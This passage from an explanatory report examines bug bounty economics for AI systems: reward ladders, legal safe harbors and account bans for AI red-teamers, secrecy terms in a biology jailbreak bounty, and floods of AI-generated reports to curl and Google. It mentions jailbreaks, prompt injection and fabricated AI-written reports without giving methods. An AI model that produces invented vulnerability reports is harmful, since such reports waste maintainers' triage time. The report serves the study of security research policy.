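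The next table gives the estimated value of each level to three imaginary researchers in India. The value of recognition is the increase in a person's chance of getting a better job (or, for the professional, a new client) multiplied by the first year's gain. All of these figures are invented. The totals add ₹1,000 for merchandise and early access, ₹6,000 for a ₹7,500 gift card that can't be spent everywhere, and an estimated ₹14,000 for the revenue share after allowing for delay and the risk of non-payment. The advisory seat counts as zero apart from its effect on job prospects, because anyone who would lose by accepting it can decline.

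| | Student | Academic | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the job or client | ₹300,000 | ₹400,000 | ₹200,000 |
| Rise in chance, low finding | 2 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Rise in chance, medium | 3 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Rise in chance, high or critical | 5 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Rise in chance, novel | 10 points | 10 points | 2 points |
| **Total value, low** | ₹6,000 | ₹2,000 | ₹1,000 |
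| **Total value, medium** | ₹10,000 | ₹3,000 | ₹2,000 |
| **Total value, high or critical** | ₹22,000 | ₹11,000 | ₹9,000 |
| **Total value, novel** | ₹51,000 | ₹61,000 | ₹25,000 |

Suppose one search in four finds a critical flaw, and the student values their time at ₹200 an hour, the academic at ₹600 and the professional at ₹2,000. The student can then justify about 27 hours of searching, the academic between four and five, and the professional just over one.

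The gift card makes up two-thirds of the professional's ₹9,000 and about a quarter of the student's ₹22,000. For the student, the card would do more harm than good only if it reduced the value of the credit by at least 40%, which seems unlikely if an employer never hears about the card. The professional has little recognition to lose, but is the most likely to know the going rate and take offense.

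Paying by gift card may soften the comparison a little. FORRT's *Effort for Payment* reports two replication studies with 3,302 participants, which supported an earlier finding that people are more sensitive to a reward's worth when it is cash than when it is goods. A small gift may therefore disappoint less than the same amount in cash, although a company would also gain less from making the gift bigger. But a card with ₹5,000 printed on it is close to cash, so the effect may be weaker for gift cards.

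### Who comes and who goes elsewhere

The median bounty in the HackerOne data from 2014 to 2020 was $367, or about ₹35,000. If another program paid that much and gave credit as valuable as CygnusAlpha's, the student would choose CygnusAlpha for a critical flaw only if the odds there were 2.3 times better. The academic would need 3.5 times better odds and the professional 4.1 times.

A little-known program may, for a while, offer researchers better odds of being paid. In Bugcrowd's public programs, only 20–22% of valid reports were the first to report a bug and earned the reward, so someone searching alone could be nearly five times as likely to be paid for a valid report. That could attract even a professional for an easy afternoon's work, but the advantage disappears if the program becomes popular.

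An academic with an original attack has a better reason to choose CygnusAlpha, because a paper can matter more than cash. The offer is worth less if the academic could publish alone, or if other researchers don't take the company's papers seriously.

Students are likely to outgrow the ladder. A first credit may help a student get an interview, but a second adds little. If another critical finding raised the student's chance of a job by one point instead of five, its value would fall from ₹22,000 to ₹10,000. By then the student would also be good enough to earn bounties elsewhere. The company would have helped to train a researcher for its competitors, and would have to offer more money or more interesting work to keep the student. Wang and colleagues attributed most of the increase in bugs that newcomers reported to Google to a few very productive people, who are probably the hardest to attract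 with a gift card.

Some people prefer rewards other than cash. Five of the 24 bug hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues considered merchandise sufficient, and three were content with a boost to their reputation. Riedl, Füller and colleagues ran a design contest, described in *Cash or Non-Cash?* (2024), in which the 1,205 people who signed up could choose their prize. Just under half picked something other than cash, such as an internship or a donation to charity, while 28% picked cash and the rest didn't choose.

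However, only about 8% of the people who picked a non-cash prize went on to submit a design, compared with 21% of those who picked cash and 50% of those who made no choice. If a company surveyed its researchers, many of those who favored non-cash rewards would be people who never send a report.

That contest had a nonprofit purpose. In a later experiment, Riedl and colleagues randomly varied both the prize and whether the host was a business or a nonprofit. They estimated that people offered a non-cash prize spent about half as long on the task as those offered cash when the host was a business, and about the same time when it was a nonprofit. With 120 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but people may well be less willing to work for non-cash rewards when someone else profits. None of the online gig workers chose the non-cash prize.

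Attracting people who like the terms can still be valuable. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *High Incentives, Sorting on Skills -- Or just a Taste for Competition?*, ran a ten-day programming contest for elite software developers. Those who had chosen the competitive format performed twice as well as equally skilled developers who had not, because they worked longer hours. Raising a group's prize from nothing to $1,000 had about the same effect. A ladder of credits might select keen people in the same way, although the experiment tested a taste for competition rather than recognition.

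### Two problems with the ladder

CygnusAlpha ranks novelty above severity on a single scale. Its definition of a critical flaw includes stolen data, stolen credentials and a complete jailbreak. A researcher who copies every customer's data with a well-known trick therefore gets a gift card, while one with a new but fairly harmless trick may qualify for the card as well as the paper, the board seat and up to ₹50,000 of revenue. On the values above, the academic would choose a novel finding over a critical one even if the novel one took five times as long, whereas customers would probably want researchers to put critical flaws first.

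The gap also gives researchers a reason to present an ordinary flaw as a new technique, or to withhold a critical one while they look for a novel angle. The company could avoid this by paying cash for severity and giving recognition for novelty. Suppose it receives three critical reports and one novel one in a year. Under the current rules it could owe ₹90,000, from four ₹10,000 cards and one ₹50,000 share. The same money would pay ₹22,500 for each of the four reports, and the researcher who made the novel finding would still get the paper.

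Spreading the money this way might make submissions less original. In a field experiment with a large life sciences company, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) found that giving the whole prize to one winner produced more novel ideas than sharing the same amount among the ten best. A company that mostly wants new research therefore has a reason to concentrate rewards, but a small company with live customer data should probably worry about known attacks first.

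The other problem is who settles disputes. If a researcher disagrees with a severity rating, CygnusAlpha offers a 30-minute video call and then brings in a "neutral third party" from its advisory board. A board member also has the final say in disputes over when to publish. But seats on the board are among the rewards, so the mediator may owe a title, a paper and a share of revenue to CygnusAlpha. A member who earned a seat with a novel finding also has a reason to keep the board small, and may be competing with the researcher for the next finding.

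Individual members may be fair, but a researcher who has just lost an argument about money has little reason to assume so. The company could let both sides agree on an outsider and pay that person a fixed fee whatever the result. For small disputes, it could grant the upgrade, because the cash difference between a medium and a high rating is at most ₹10,000, and an hour or two of an expert's time could easily cost that much.

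### An experiment that would settle the question

A bounty platform could test whether small payments help by randomly assigning researchers to one of six offers before they decide whether to take part. Each offer would pair no cash, $75 or $750 with either public credit or no public credit for a valid report. The larger amount matters because Gneezy and Rustichini's results suggest that people may react to $75 and $750 in opposite ways.

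Suppose that out of every 1,000 people invited, 10 send a valid report when offered neither reward, 20 when offered only credit and 20 when offered only $75. If the effects of the two rewards add up, 30 should respond to both. A result of 25 would mean that the money partly crowds out the credit but still brings in more reports than credit alone. A result below 20 would mean that adding the money reduces the number of reports, so the company should offer only credit.

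With response rates this low, an experiment needs about 3,800 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 30 responses per 1,000. Testing whether the effects of the two rewards add up takes about 6,000 in each group, or 36,000 altogether. CygnusAlpha couldn't run a test that large alone, but YesWeHack, which has about 130,000 researchers, could.

The number of reports wouldn't be enough to judge the offers. The platform should also count:

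- different flaws, after removing duplicates
- severity, as rated by reviewers who don't know which offer the researcher received
- hours spent on triage, including on invalid reports
- how many students, academics and professionals responded
- how many people reported again within a year, including after the cash offer ended

Anyone testing small payments combined with recognition should publish the plan in advance, as DellaVigna and Pope did, so that nobody can later pick whichever measure looks best. Asking program managers to forecast the results would also show whether they misjudge small payments as badly as the students in Haifa did.

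The hardest part is keeping the offers separate, because researchers talk to one another. Someone who learns that a friend was offered $750 for the same work may be angrier than they would have been about a small payment alone. The platform could reduce this risk by making the same offer to everyone in a team or chat group, though this would require more participants. After the last count, it could also pay the highest amount to everyone who sent a valid report, as long as it didn't announce this beforehand.

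## How legal protection, access and secrecy rules change who takes part

Program rules affect a researcher's decision much as rewards do, and a company can usually change them for less. Researchers bear legal risk, for example, on every search, including those that find nothing. Suppose testing a product without clear permission carries a 1% chance of a legal dispute costing $30,000. That takes $300 off the expected payoff of each search. The professional in the earlier example came out $214 ahead, so this risk would make the search not worthwhile.

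Cash is an expensive way to make up for legal risk, since most searches don't earn a bounty. To offset the $300 of risk, the company would have to raise its bounty by about $1,650 for the professional and $9,300 for the student. A believable promise not to sue would have the same effect and cost only some legal drafting.

### Flaws that researchers kept to themselves

Sridhar and Ng write that nearly 25% of 1,698 HackerOne researchers had withheld a flaw for fear of liability, because the company had no disclosure policy. The original survey, in HackerOne's *The 2018 Hacker Report*, gives a slightly different reason, that the company had no channel for reporting the flaw. The two reasons overlap, since HackerOne calls silence the legally safest choice when a company has no policy, but the published result doesn't show how many researchers withheld a flaw out of fear.

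In HackerOne's *2020 Hacker Report*, which drew on over 3,150 responses, nearly two-thirds of researchers said they had found a bug and chosen not to report it. Their reasons included "threatening legal language" on the company's website (38%), the lack of an obvious reporting channel (21%) and the company's failure to answer earlier reports (15%). If these percentages cover only the people who had withheld a bug, legal threats had led about a quarter of all respondents to withhold one at least once. In *The 2021 Hacker Report*, 19% said they had withheld a bug because the company didn't offer a bounty, so legal threats may deter about as many people as the lack of a bounty.

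These surveys are old, and HackerOne sells the disclosure programs that would solve the problem. They also count people rather than flaws, so someone who once withheld a trivial bug counts as much as someone who regularly withholds serious ones. On the other hand, everyone in the 2018 and 2020 surveys had already reported at least one valid flaw through HackerOne, so those surveys left out people who were too worried about the law to start.

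### What a safe harbor covers

In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, thinks the policy doesn't necessarily protect all AI research. Someone who gets a chatbot to write racist abuse hasn't broken into anything, and it isn't obvious that this counts as security research. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

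HackerOne launched a standard safe harbor for AI testing in January 2026. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026) promises not to sue or report people for good-faith testing of its AI systems, even if they bypass technical protections. The company also waives terms of service that would restrict this testing. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will confirm on request that the researcher acted in good faith. Researchers must avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to make the system safer. They may not be protected if they refuse to hand over a finding without payment.

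The promise of legal protection covers only the company's own systems. This leaves a gap for AI agents, because one attack may pass through an email service, a website and a model that belong to three different companies, and the researcher needs permission from all three. GitHub's ordinary bounty program reduces the legal risk by sharing technical details with another affected company only after that company commits not to take legal action, and by sharing the researcher's identity only with written consent.

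HackerOne turns on its ordinary safe harbor by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. Adopting the AI version doesn't change a program's scope, so a researcher may have full legal permission to test for jailbreaks but be ineligible for payment for finding one.

No company can promise how the government will react. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought in a well-known bug hunter to help assess Amazon's concerns about the security of its models. The Trump administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat", and the dispute raised worries that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Anthropic had invited this work, so it was not a bounty report, but other researchers could easily conclude that some findings are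 politically risky.

### Account bans

A promise not to sue doesn't necessarily stop a company from closing a researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore proposes both a legal safe harbor and a technical one that protects safety researchers from account suspension.

HackerOne's AI statement doesn't mention account suspension. A researcher could argue that a company can't ban people for testing it has authorized, but an automated filter may close the account before anyone at the company knows it belongs to a researcher. This matters more for hosted models than for software people can install, because researchers can't test a hosted model without an account. A ban may also take away a tool the researcher needs for other work. Opening a second account is a poor solution, since OpenAI's safety program treats ban evasion as a flaw in itself.

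Companies have reason to be careful, because criminals can also claim to be researchers. The 2024 proposal suggests that companies delegate the authorization of research accounts. If universities did the vetting, this would work well for academics but do little for talented amateurs with no affiliation. A company could also give any researcher with a few valid reports a separate, closely monitored test account, so that a suspension wouldn't affect their ordinary account.

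Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large general-purpose models) offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Google's rules on prohibited uses of generative AI partly address this by making an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. However, the exception depends on the user's purpose, so it doesn't help much if a filter checks only the prompt.

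### What 264 AI companies tell researchers

Piao and colleagues looked for disclosure policies at 264 AI companies and found them at 168. They chose the companies from nine lists of AI products published by the market research company Gartner, because many companies that advertise AI barely use it. They checked standard security files, bounty platforms, search engines and each company's website. They may have missed a few policies, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably not have found those either.

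The team sorted the policies' text into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. Two people independently coded a sample of 100 passages from the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws, and they mostly agreed. The team also used archived web pages to trace how these policies changed.

| Treatment of AI flaws | Companies |
|---|---|
| Encouraged reports and explained what qualifies | 9 |
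| Added AI products or flaws to ordinary rules | 29 |
| Offered a separate, unpaid channel | 8 |
| Accepted reports but had no rules on AI | 115 |
| Rejected AI reports | 7 |
| Had no reporting channel | 96 |

The first three rows and the fifth add up to 53 companies that told researchers their position on AI, slightly more than the paper's count of 48 elsewhere. Both counts are only about a fifth of the companies. Model developers did best, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel. Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

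A company with no rules on AI may still accept reports. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed prompt injection flaws although its policy didn't mention them. But the researcher has to do the work before finding out whether the company will accept the report, which lowers the expected payoff.

Legal protection was rarer than a reporting channel. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the rest. In total, roughly 54 companies, or one in five of the sample, offered one. The true share may be a little higher if some companies relied on a bounty platform's standard terms. The policies that covered AI were more complete in almost every respect, so the gap between the two groups doesn't mean that thinking about AI makes companies more protective.

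The earliest AI rule the team found dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope. The paper names Asana as the first company to accept prompt injection reports, in 2020, but that date is doubtful because the paper gives two different months and the term only came into general use in 2022. Three companies made AI-related changes in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024. More than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025, seven of them for the first time. Of the 205 changes, 38% concerned what qualified and 19% what didn't.

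Companies that accepted AI flaws generally paid at least as much for them as for other flaws. Of 33 programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same rates as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

The rules still exclude many publicly reported AI problems. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 319 reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, yet policies often excluded harmful output and usually excluded hallucinations. Although the incident data overrepresent events that make the news, people who study bias or misinformation have much less reason to join these programs than people who study data leaks.

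### A common way to report AI flaws

In 2025, more than 30 AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, proposed a shared system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes Longpre calling the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West" and reports that some people were simply posting their jailbreaks on social media.

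Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes the group's first proposal, a standard report form with rules of conduct. The form borrows from software security and is meant to make flaws easier to reproduce and rank. Researchers would have to avoid harming users, protect people's privacy and report responsibly. The group also proposes that companies run disclosure programs with a broad scope and a safe harbor, and that a shared system pass each report to everyone it affects. HackerOne, which supports the plan and would probably gain business from it, points out that flaws can carry over from one AI platform to another.

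A common reporting form mainly saves researchers time. Someone whose jailbreak works on five companies' models could write one report instead of five. But sharing could cost them money if one company passed the report on and the other four then treated the flaw as already known. A shared system would need to record the finder's name and the date, and companies would have to accept that record when deciding who was first.

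Longpre's group has since tried out its ideas with hundreds of testers at the hacker conference DEF CON and then built a working demo, FLARE-AI, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It isn't yet known whether such a system brings in more researchers. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that people who find jailbreaks still had no safe and reliable way to tell the companies.

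### What a promise of silence costs

Everyone accepted into OpenAI's biology bounty signs a non-disclosure agreement. In the 2025 round, the agreement covered all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications, and OpenAI used the same wording in April 2026. OpenAI kept the agreement when it made the program permanent in July.

In its announcements, OpenAI describes the bounty as part of its work to strengthen safeguards around biology, but gives no separate reason for the secrecy. The likely reason is that a published universal jailbreak could help someone get dangerous instructions from the model before OpenAI blocked it, and the model's answers might themselves be dangerous. That is a good argument for keeping successful prompts and answers secret, but a less convincing one for failed attempts or for "communications", which would include a complaint that OpenAI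 took months to reply.

Secrecy rules hurt academics most. Suppose an academic expects a 5% chance of winning the $50,000 reward and a 30% chance of learning something publishable, which would be worth $10,000 to their career.

| | Free to publish | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Expected value of publication | $3,000 | $0 |
| Total | $5,500 | $2,500 |

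OpenAI would have to raise the reward to $110,000 to make up the difference. A professional who never publishes would lose nothing by signing, so the agreement shifts participation toward people who work for cash. Jailbreak specialists may also worry that if they later publish a related method, it could be hard to prove they had thought of it before joining.

Google describes its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence" and says this applies to generative AI too. To earn a reward, researchers must give the company reasonable notice and time to fix the flaw, but Google doesn't try to control what they publish afterward. It also comments on drafts when researchers share them. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's general disclosure policy similarly supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing.

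The contrast is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Google excluded jailbreaks from its program when it set out this position. A company can much more easily let researchers publish a flaw that its engineers can fully repair.

OpenAI could still restore some of the lost value with dated public records that leave out the prompts, or with an end date for secrecy about failed attempts. If this kept half the value of a full paper, the academic's total would rise from $2,500 to $4,000 with no change in the reward.

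### Open to everyone or by invitation

Companies also decide who may take part. Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer studied this choice using more than 480,000 submissions to Bugcrowd from 2012 to mid-2021. They compared 180 programs that were always public with 2,197 that were always private.

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs | 8% | 92% |
| Share of submissions | 50% | 50% |
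| Share of distinct flaws | 41% | 59% |
| Share of high-priority distinct flaws | 34% | 66% |
| Researchers' average past earnings when they first submitted | $1,480 | $27,908 |

Private programs got better reports, but the average public program received about 12 times as many submissions as the average private one and nearly nine times as many distinct flaws. Public programs therefore seem to find more flaws in total but require more triage. Sridhar and Ng note that public programs on HackerOne attract 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports.

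These comparisons can't show what would happen if a company changed its policy, because public and private programs may differ in size, age and fame. Zrahia and colleagues provide better evidence from 86 programs that started private and later opened to everyone. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in these programs with the change over the same period in programs that stayed private. The two groups had followed similar trends before the switch.

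Opening a program added about 23 submissions a week, including six new flaws, seven duplicates and ten others that were presumably mostly invalid. About ten researchers a week were new to the program. If checking a submission costs $100, the company spent roughly $390 on triage for each additional flaw, before paying any bounty. That looks cheap for a serious flaw but expensive for a trivial one, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between them.

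The initial surge faded after three or four weeks, though activity stayed above its earlier level. Programs that opened later gained more. By the study's estimates, a program that opened at launch would get about three extra flaws a week, and one that opened after a year would get about five, with no clear increase in duplicates. Zrahia and colleagues suggest starting with invited experts, who find the obvious flaws efficiently, and opening the program to others once the experts lose interest.

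But the companies chose when to open their programs, and some may have raised rewards, added products or advertised the program at the same time. Any of these would make opening look more effective than it was. Only eight programs opened after more than two years, so the benefit of waiting that long is particularly uncertain.

The same sequence could work for each new AI model, with invited researchers testing it first and everyone else joining a few months later. Inviting people by their bounty record could still exclude a linguist or a biologist who is good at breaking language models. OpenAI's biology program partly solves this by letting anyone apply with their name, affiliation and a summary of their experience. The program probably can't follow the rest of the advice and open to everyone, because that would invite many strangers to try to extract dangerous biological information, which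 its safeguards are supposed to prevent.

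## What happens to rewards when AI makes reports cheap

Bounties pay for searching, which used to take a skilled person days or weeks. AI tools can now do much of that work for very little money, but somebody still has to check each result. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, gave an example in his October 2026 talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The security software company Contrast Security estimated that an AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them all, at half an hour each, would cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about nine cents to produce and would cost about $36 to check.

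An outsider with access to the code could run the same scan and send every finding to a bounty program. If the program paid $500 for a valid flaw, one valid finding in 3,560 would more than cover the cost of the scan, but the company would also have to check the other 3,559. When a report took days to write, few people sent one they didn't believe in. That restraint disappears when reports are quick and inexpensive to produce, and the main constraint becomes the company's capacity to check them.

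### The cost of a valid flaw

A company that pays only for valid reports still has to check the invalid ones:

total cost per valid flaw = bounty + triage cost per report ÷ share of reports that are valid

Curl, a free program and code library for transferring data, shows how quickly the last term can change. It has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. The share of its security reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in 2024 to less than 5% in 2025. The next table applies both shares to an imaginary program that pays $1,000 per flaw and spends two hours checking each report, at $100 an hour.

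| Share valid | Reports per valid flaw | Triage | Bounty | Total cost per valid flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | $1,333 | $1,000 | $2,333 |
| 5% | 20 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The total cost per flaw more than doubles, although the bounty and the time per report stay the same. When only 5% of reports are valid, the bounty is just a fifth of that cost. Halving the bounty would save $500 per flaw, but that saving would disappear if the cut put off enough good researchers to lower the valid share from 5% to 4.4%. Raising the valid share back to 15% would save $2,667 per flaw.

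The security company Sophos reports in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that its public program has paid $599,695 for 1,343 flaws since December 2017, out of 7,091 submissions. It paid for 19% of submissions, and the bounties averaged $447 per paid flaw, or $85 per submission received. If checking a submission costs more than $85 on average, which is less than an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, Sophos has spent more on triage than on rewards. At $100 a submission, triage would add $528 to the cost of each paid flaw, bringing the total to about $975.

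The worst reports cost far more than the average. One recent report was so vivid that Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce the flaw before finding that the reporter had made it up. If five engineers spent six hours each, that report cost nearly seven times the average bounty.

Published estimates of what a program costs can leave out staff time. In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson put the average at about $84,000 a year, less than the $130,000 it would cost to hire two more software engineers. That figure covers only payouts. They divided each program's total payouts, as listed in HackerOne's public directory around the start of 2019, by the number of days since launch. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $46,000 to $122,000, because a few large programs spend far more than the rest.

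Adding the cost of triage could easily reverse the comparison. Walshe and Simpson's average program received 156 valid reports a year. If one report in five was valid, the company had to check 780 reports. At $100 each, that adds $78,000 and brings the total to $162,000. If only one in 20 was valid, triage alone would cost $312,000. The paper mentions that program operators worried about the cost of processing poor reports, but it doesn't estimate it.

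### Curl after the bounty

In January 2026, curl received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* of January 16, 2026, Stenberg's newsletter. At the end of that month the project stopped paying. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it wrote that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". (Slop is low-quality material that people produce with AI.)

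Curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub, and the number of reports dropped sharply in February. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg wondered whether this was partly because people had not yet worked out where to send their reports. GitHub proved a poor fit, partly because it emailed the full text of secret reports. On March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

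The reports returned in greater numbers than ever, but they were much better. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April curl was getting about twice as many reports as in 2025, and that 15–16% were vulnerabilities. Nearly everyone submitting reports was using AI. In a typical week that month, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, according to *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026.

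By late May, more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, describes spending almost every day on them. Each report meant verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, working out when the flaw first appeared, writing a public notice, and discussing it with the reporter and the rest of the team.

Good reports also take longer to check than bad ones. In the October talk, Stenberg put the time at hours to days per report. If a careful check takes six hours instead of two, it costs $600, and with 15% of reports valid, the triage cost per valid flaw is $4,000. The cost was the same in the bad year, when a check took two hours and only 5% of reports were valid. So better reports didn't necessarily reduce the triage cost per flaw, and there were far more flaws to triage.

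Curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team caught up on neglected work and rested. They kept supporting paying customers, so a worried company could have bought a support contract, but none did. It was too early to tell whether attackers had gained anything from the pause.

Curl paid no reward for the report of its most serious flaw of the year. An Anthropic employee found the flaw in September using the company's OSS Scanner, which searches important open-source projects for flaws. It could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely but still rated the flaw high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release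 forward by two weeks.

On October 26, curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public. More than 90% of recent submissions were clearly below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hoped that outsiders would help assess and fix these flaws, but acknowledged that each report would take as much work as before. The change also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit each flaw. Curl considered dismissing low-severity flaws, but if it refuses to issue a CVE number for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organization will issue one.

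Secrecy may already have been less useful by then, because people who run the same tools find the same flaws. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking software HAProxy, wrote in a discussion under a LinkedIn post by Stenberg that embargoes are pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone else can publish them the next day, according to Elektroniktidningen, which quoted the discussion. This also weakens the case for paying the first reporter, because if 50 people run a new model on the same code in the same week, the first to report a flaw may just have started earliest.

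In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created a vulnerability | 1 | 2% |

Of the 45 findings, 41 identified something worth fixing, but a bounty that pays only for vulnerabilities would have paid nothing for 40 of the 45. Ordinary bugs made up about 43% of all the reports curl received earlier in the year. The 11% share of vulnerabilities isn't strictly comparable with April's 15–16%, because curl had since raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Nearly two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and Stenberg was thinking about leaving the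 scheme if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Does curl show that money isn't needed?

For every 100 reports in 2024, curl received roughly 200–250 in 2025 and 400–500 by May 2026. Based on the share confirmed each year, about 15 of these were real vulnerabilities in 2024, at most about 12 in 2025 and 60–80 in 2026. Curl paid bounties in 2024 and 2025 but not in 2026. A well-known project can evidently get many good reports without paying for them, at least while AI makes them easy to produce.

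Some of the people who sent these reports were still paid for the work, though not by curl. Anthropic pays the staff who run its scanner. According to *Daniel's week* of June 12, 2026, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code in some kind of cooperation with OpenAI, which led to 22 reported issues and, by mid-June, one confirmed vulnerability. Companies that sell AI models or security services gain publicity when they find flaws in famous software, but they have much less reason to search an unknown startup's chatbot for free.

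It is much less clear that ending the bounty improved the reports. The tools got better at the same time, and Stenberg attributes most of the improvement to them. When a reader asked what curl had changed, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 25 other projects said they had seen a similar shift. One was Firefox, which has a long-standing bounty program, so ending a bounty can't have been the cause there.

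February's drop in reports doesn't isolate the effect of pay either, because curl changed the pay and the platform at the same time. When it restored only the platform, the reports came back. This suggests visibility mattered more than cash, but better tools may have arrived during the same weeks.

Curl's totals also don't show which flaws nobody looked for. An expert who might have spent a month on a difficult attack for $10,000 may have gone to another program, and curl's maintainers couldn't know. To measure this, a platform could end cash rewards at randomly chosen programs on the same day and compare the severe flaws found there with those found at programs that kept paying.

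### Google and Intel stop paying

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software it publishes, such as the programming language Go. This was one of the programs whose rewards stayed the same in Wang and colleagues' study. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*, 2026). It still accepts reports about the security of the software's supply chain, and may accept reports of some product flaws through its Cloud program, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

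Press reports added details that aren't in Google's statement. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* refers to thousands of reports. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* says the pause lasts until the end of the year, while ITPro says it lasts at least until the first quarter of 2027. Google promised only an update in that quarter.

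A report can be "not valid" without being fabricated. Later in October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that fabricated reports to curl had practically disappeared since the spring. Yet even in April, 84–85% of curl's reports weren't vulnerabilities, which a company could fairly call the vast majority. Google may have been receiving fabricated reports, perhaps because it was still paying rewards, or accurate reports of harmless bugs. These problems need different remedies, because requiring a demonstration would filter out invented bugs but not real, harmless ones.

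Google had tried a milder measure in March. For certain tiers, it began to require stronger proof, such as a reproduction in its automated testing system OSS-Fuzz or a patch the project had already accepted, according to Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*. CSO Online's article of the same title (2026) described this as a ban on AI-generated submissions, but the sentence it quotes is a request for better proof and doesn't mention how researchers find flaws. Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026) connects the March warning to the October pause. Six months of stricter rules evidently weren't enough, although they covered only part of the program.

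Intel gave no reason when it suspended a program that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw and replaced it with one that pays nothing. The suggestion that AI reports were to blame comes from Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program*, which said only that this would not be surprising. Tom's Hardware later wrote that experts suspected the same, but did not name any.

There are reasons to doubt that AI led Intel to suspend its bounty program. Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* points out that much of the program covered hardware and firmware, the low-level software built into devices, where AI may have had less effect. In January, about eight months before the suspension, Intel was considering "enhanced bounty and bonus criteria". It had also relied heavily on the program, which brought in 105 of the 231 CVEs it dealt with in 2020.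 If Intel publishes the same figure for 2027, it will give some idea of how many researchers kept reporting without pay, though better tools will again make the comparison difficult.

### When to stop paying and when to pay more

A month after Google's pause, OpenAI sharply raised its bounties for all but the least severe flaws. Clubic notes that OpenAI didn't present this as a response to AI-written reports. Both decisions can make sense, because the triage formula gives very different results for minor and severe flaws.

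A program is worth running if a valid flaw is worth more to the company than the bounty plus the triage. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest share of valid reports that a company can tolerate:

minimum share valid = triage cost per report ÷ (value of the flaw to the company − bounty)

Suppose checking a report costs $200. If a minor flaw is worth $3,000 to the company and earns a $1,000 bounty, at least 10% of reports must be valid for the company to break even. If a critical flaw is worth $200,000 and earns $30,000, one valid report in 850 is enough. A company can therefore accept many more invalid reports when looking for critical flaws than when looking for minor ones.

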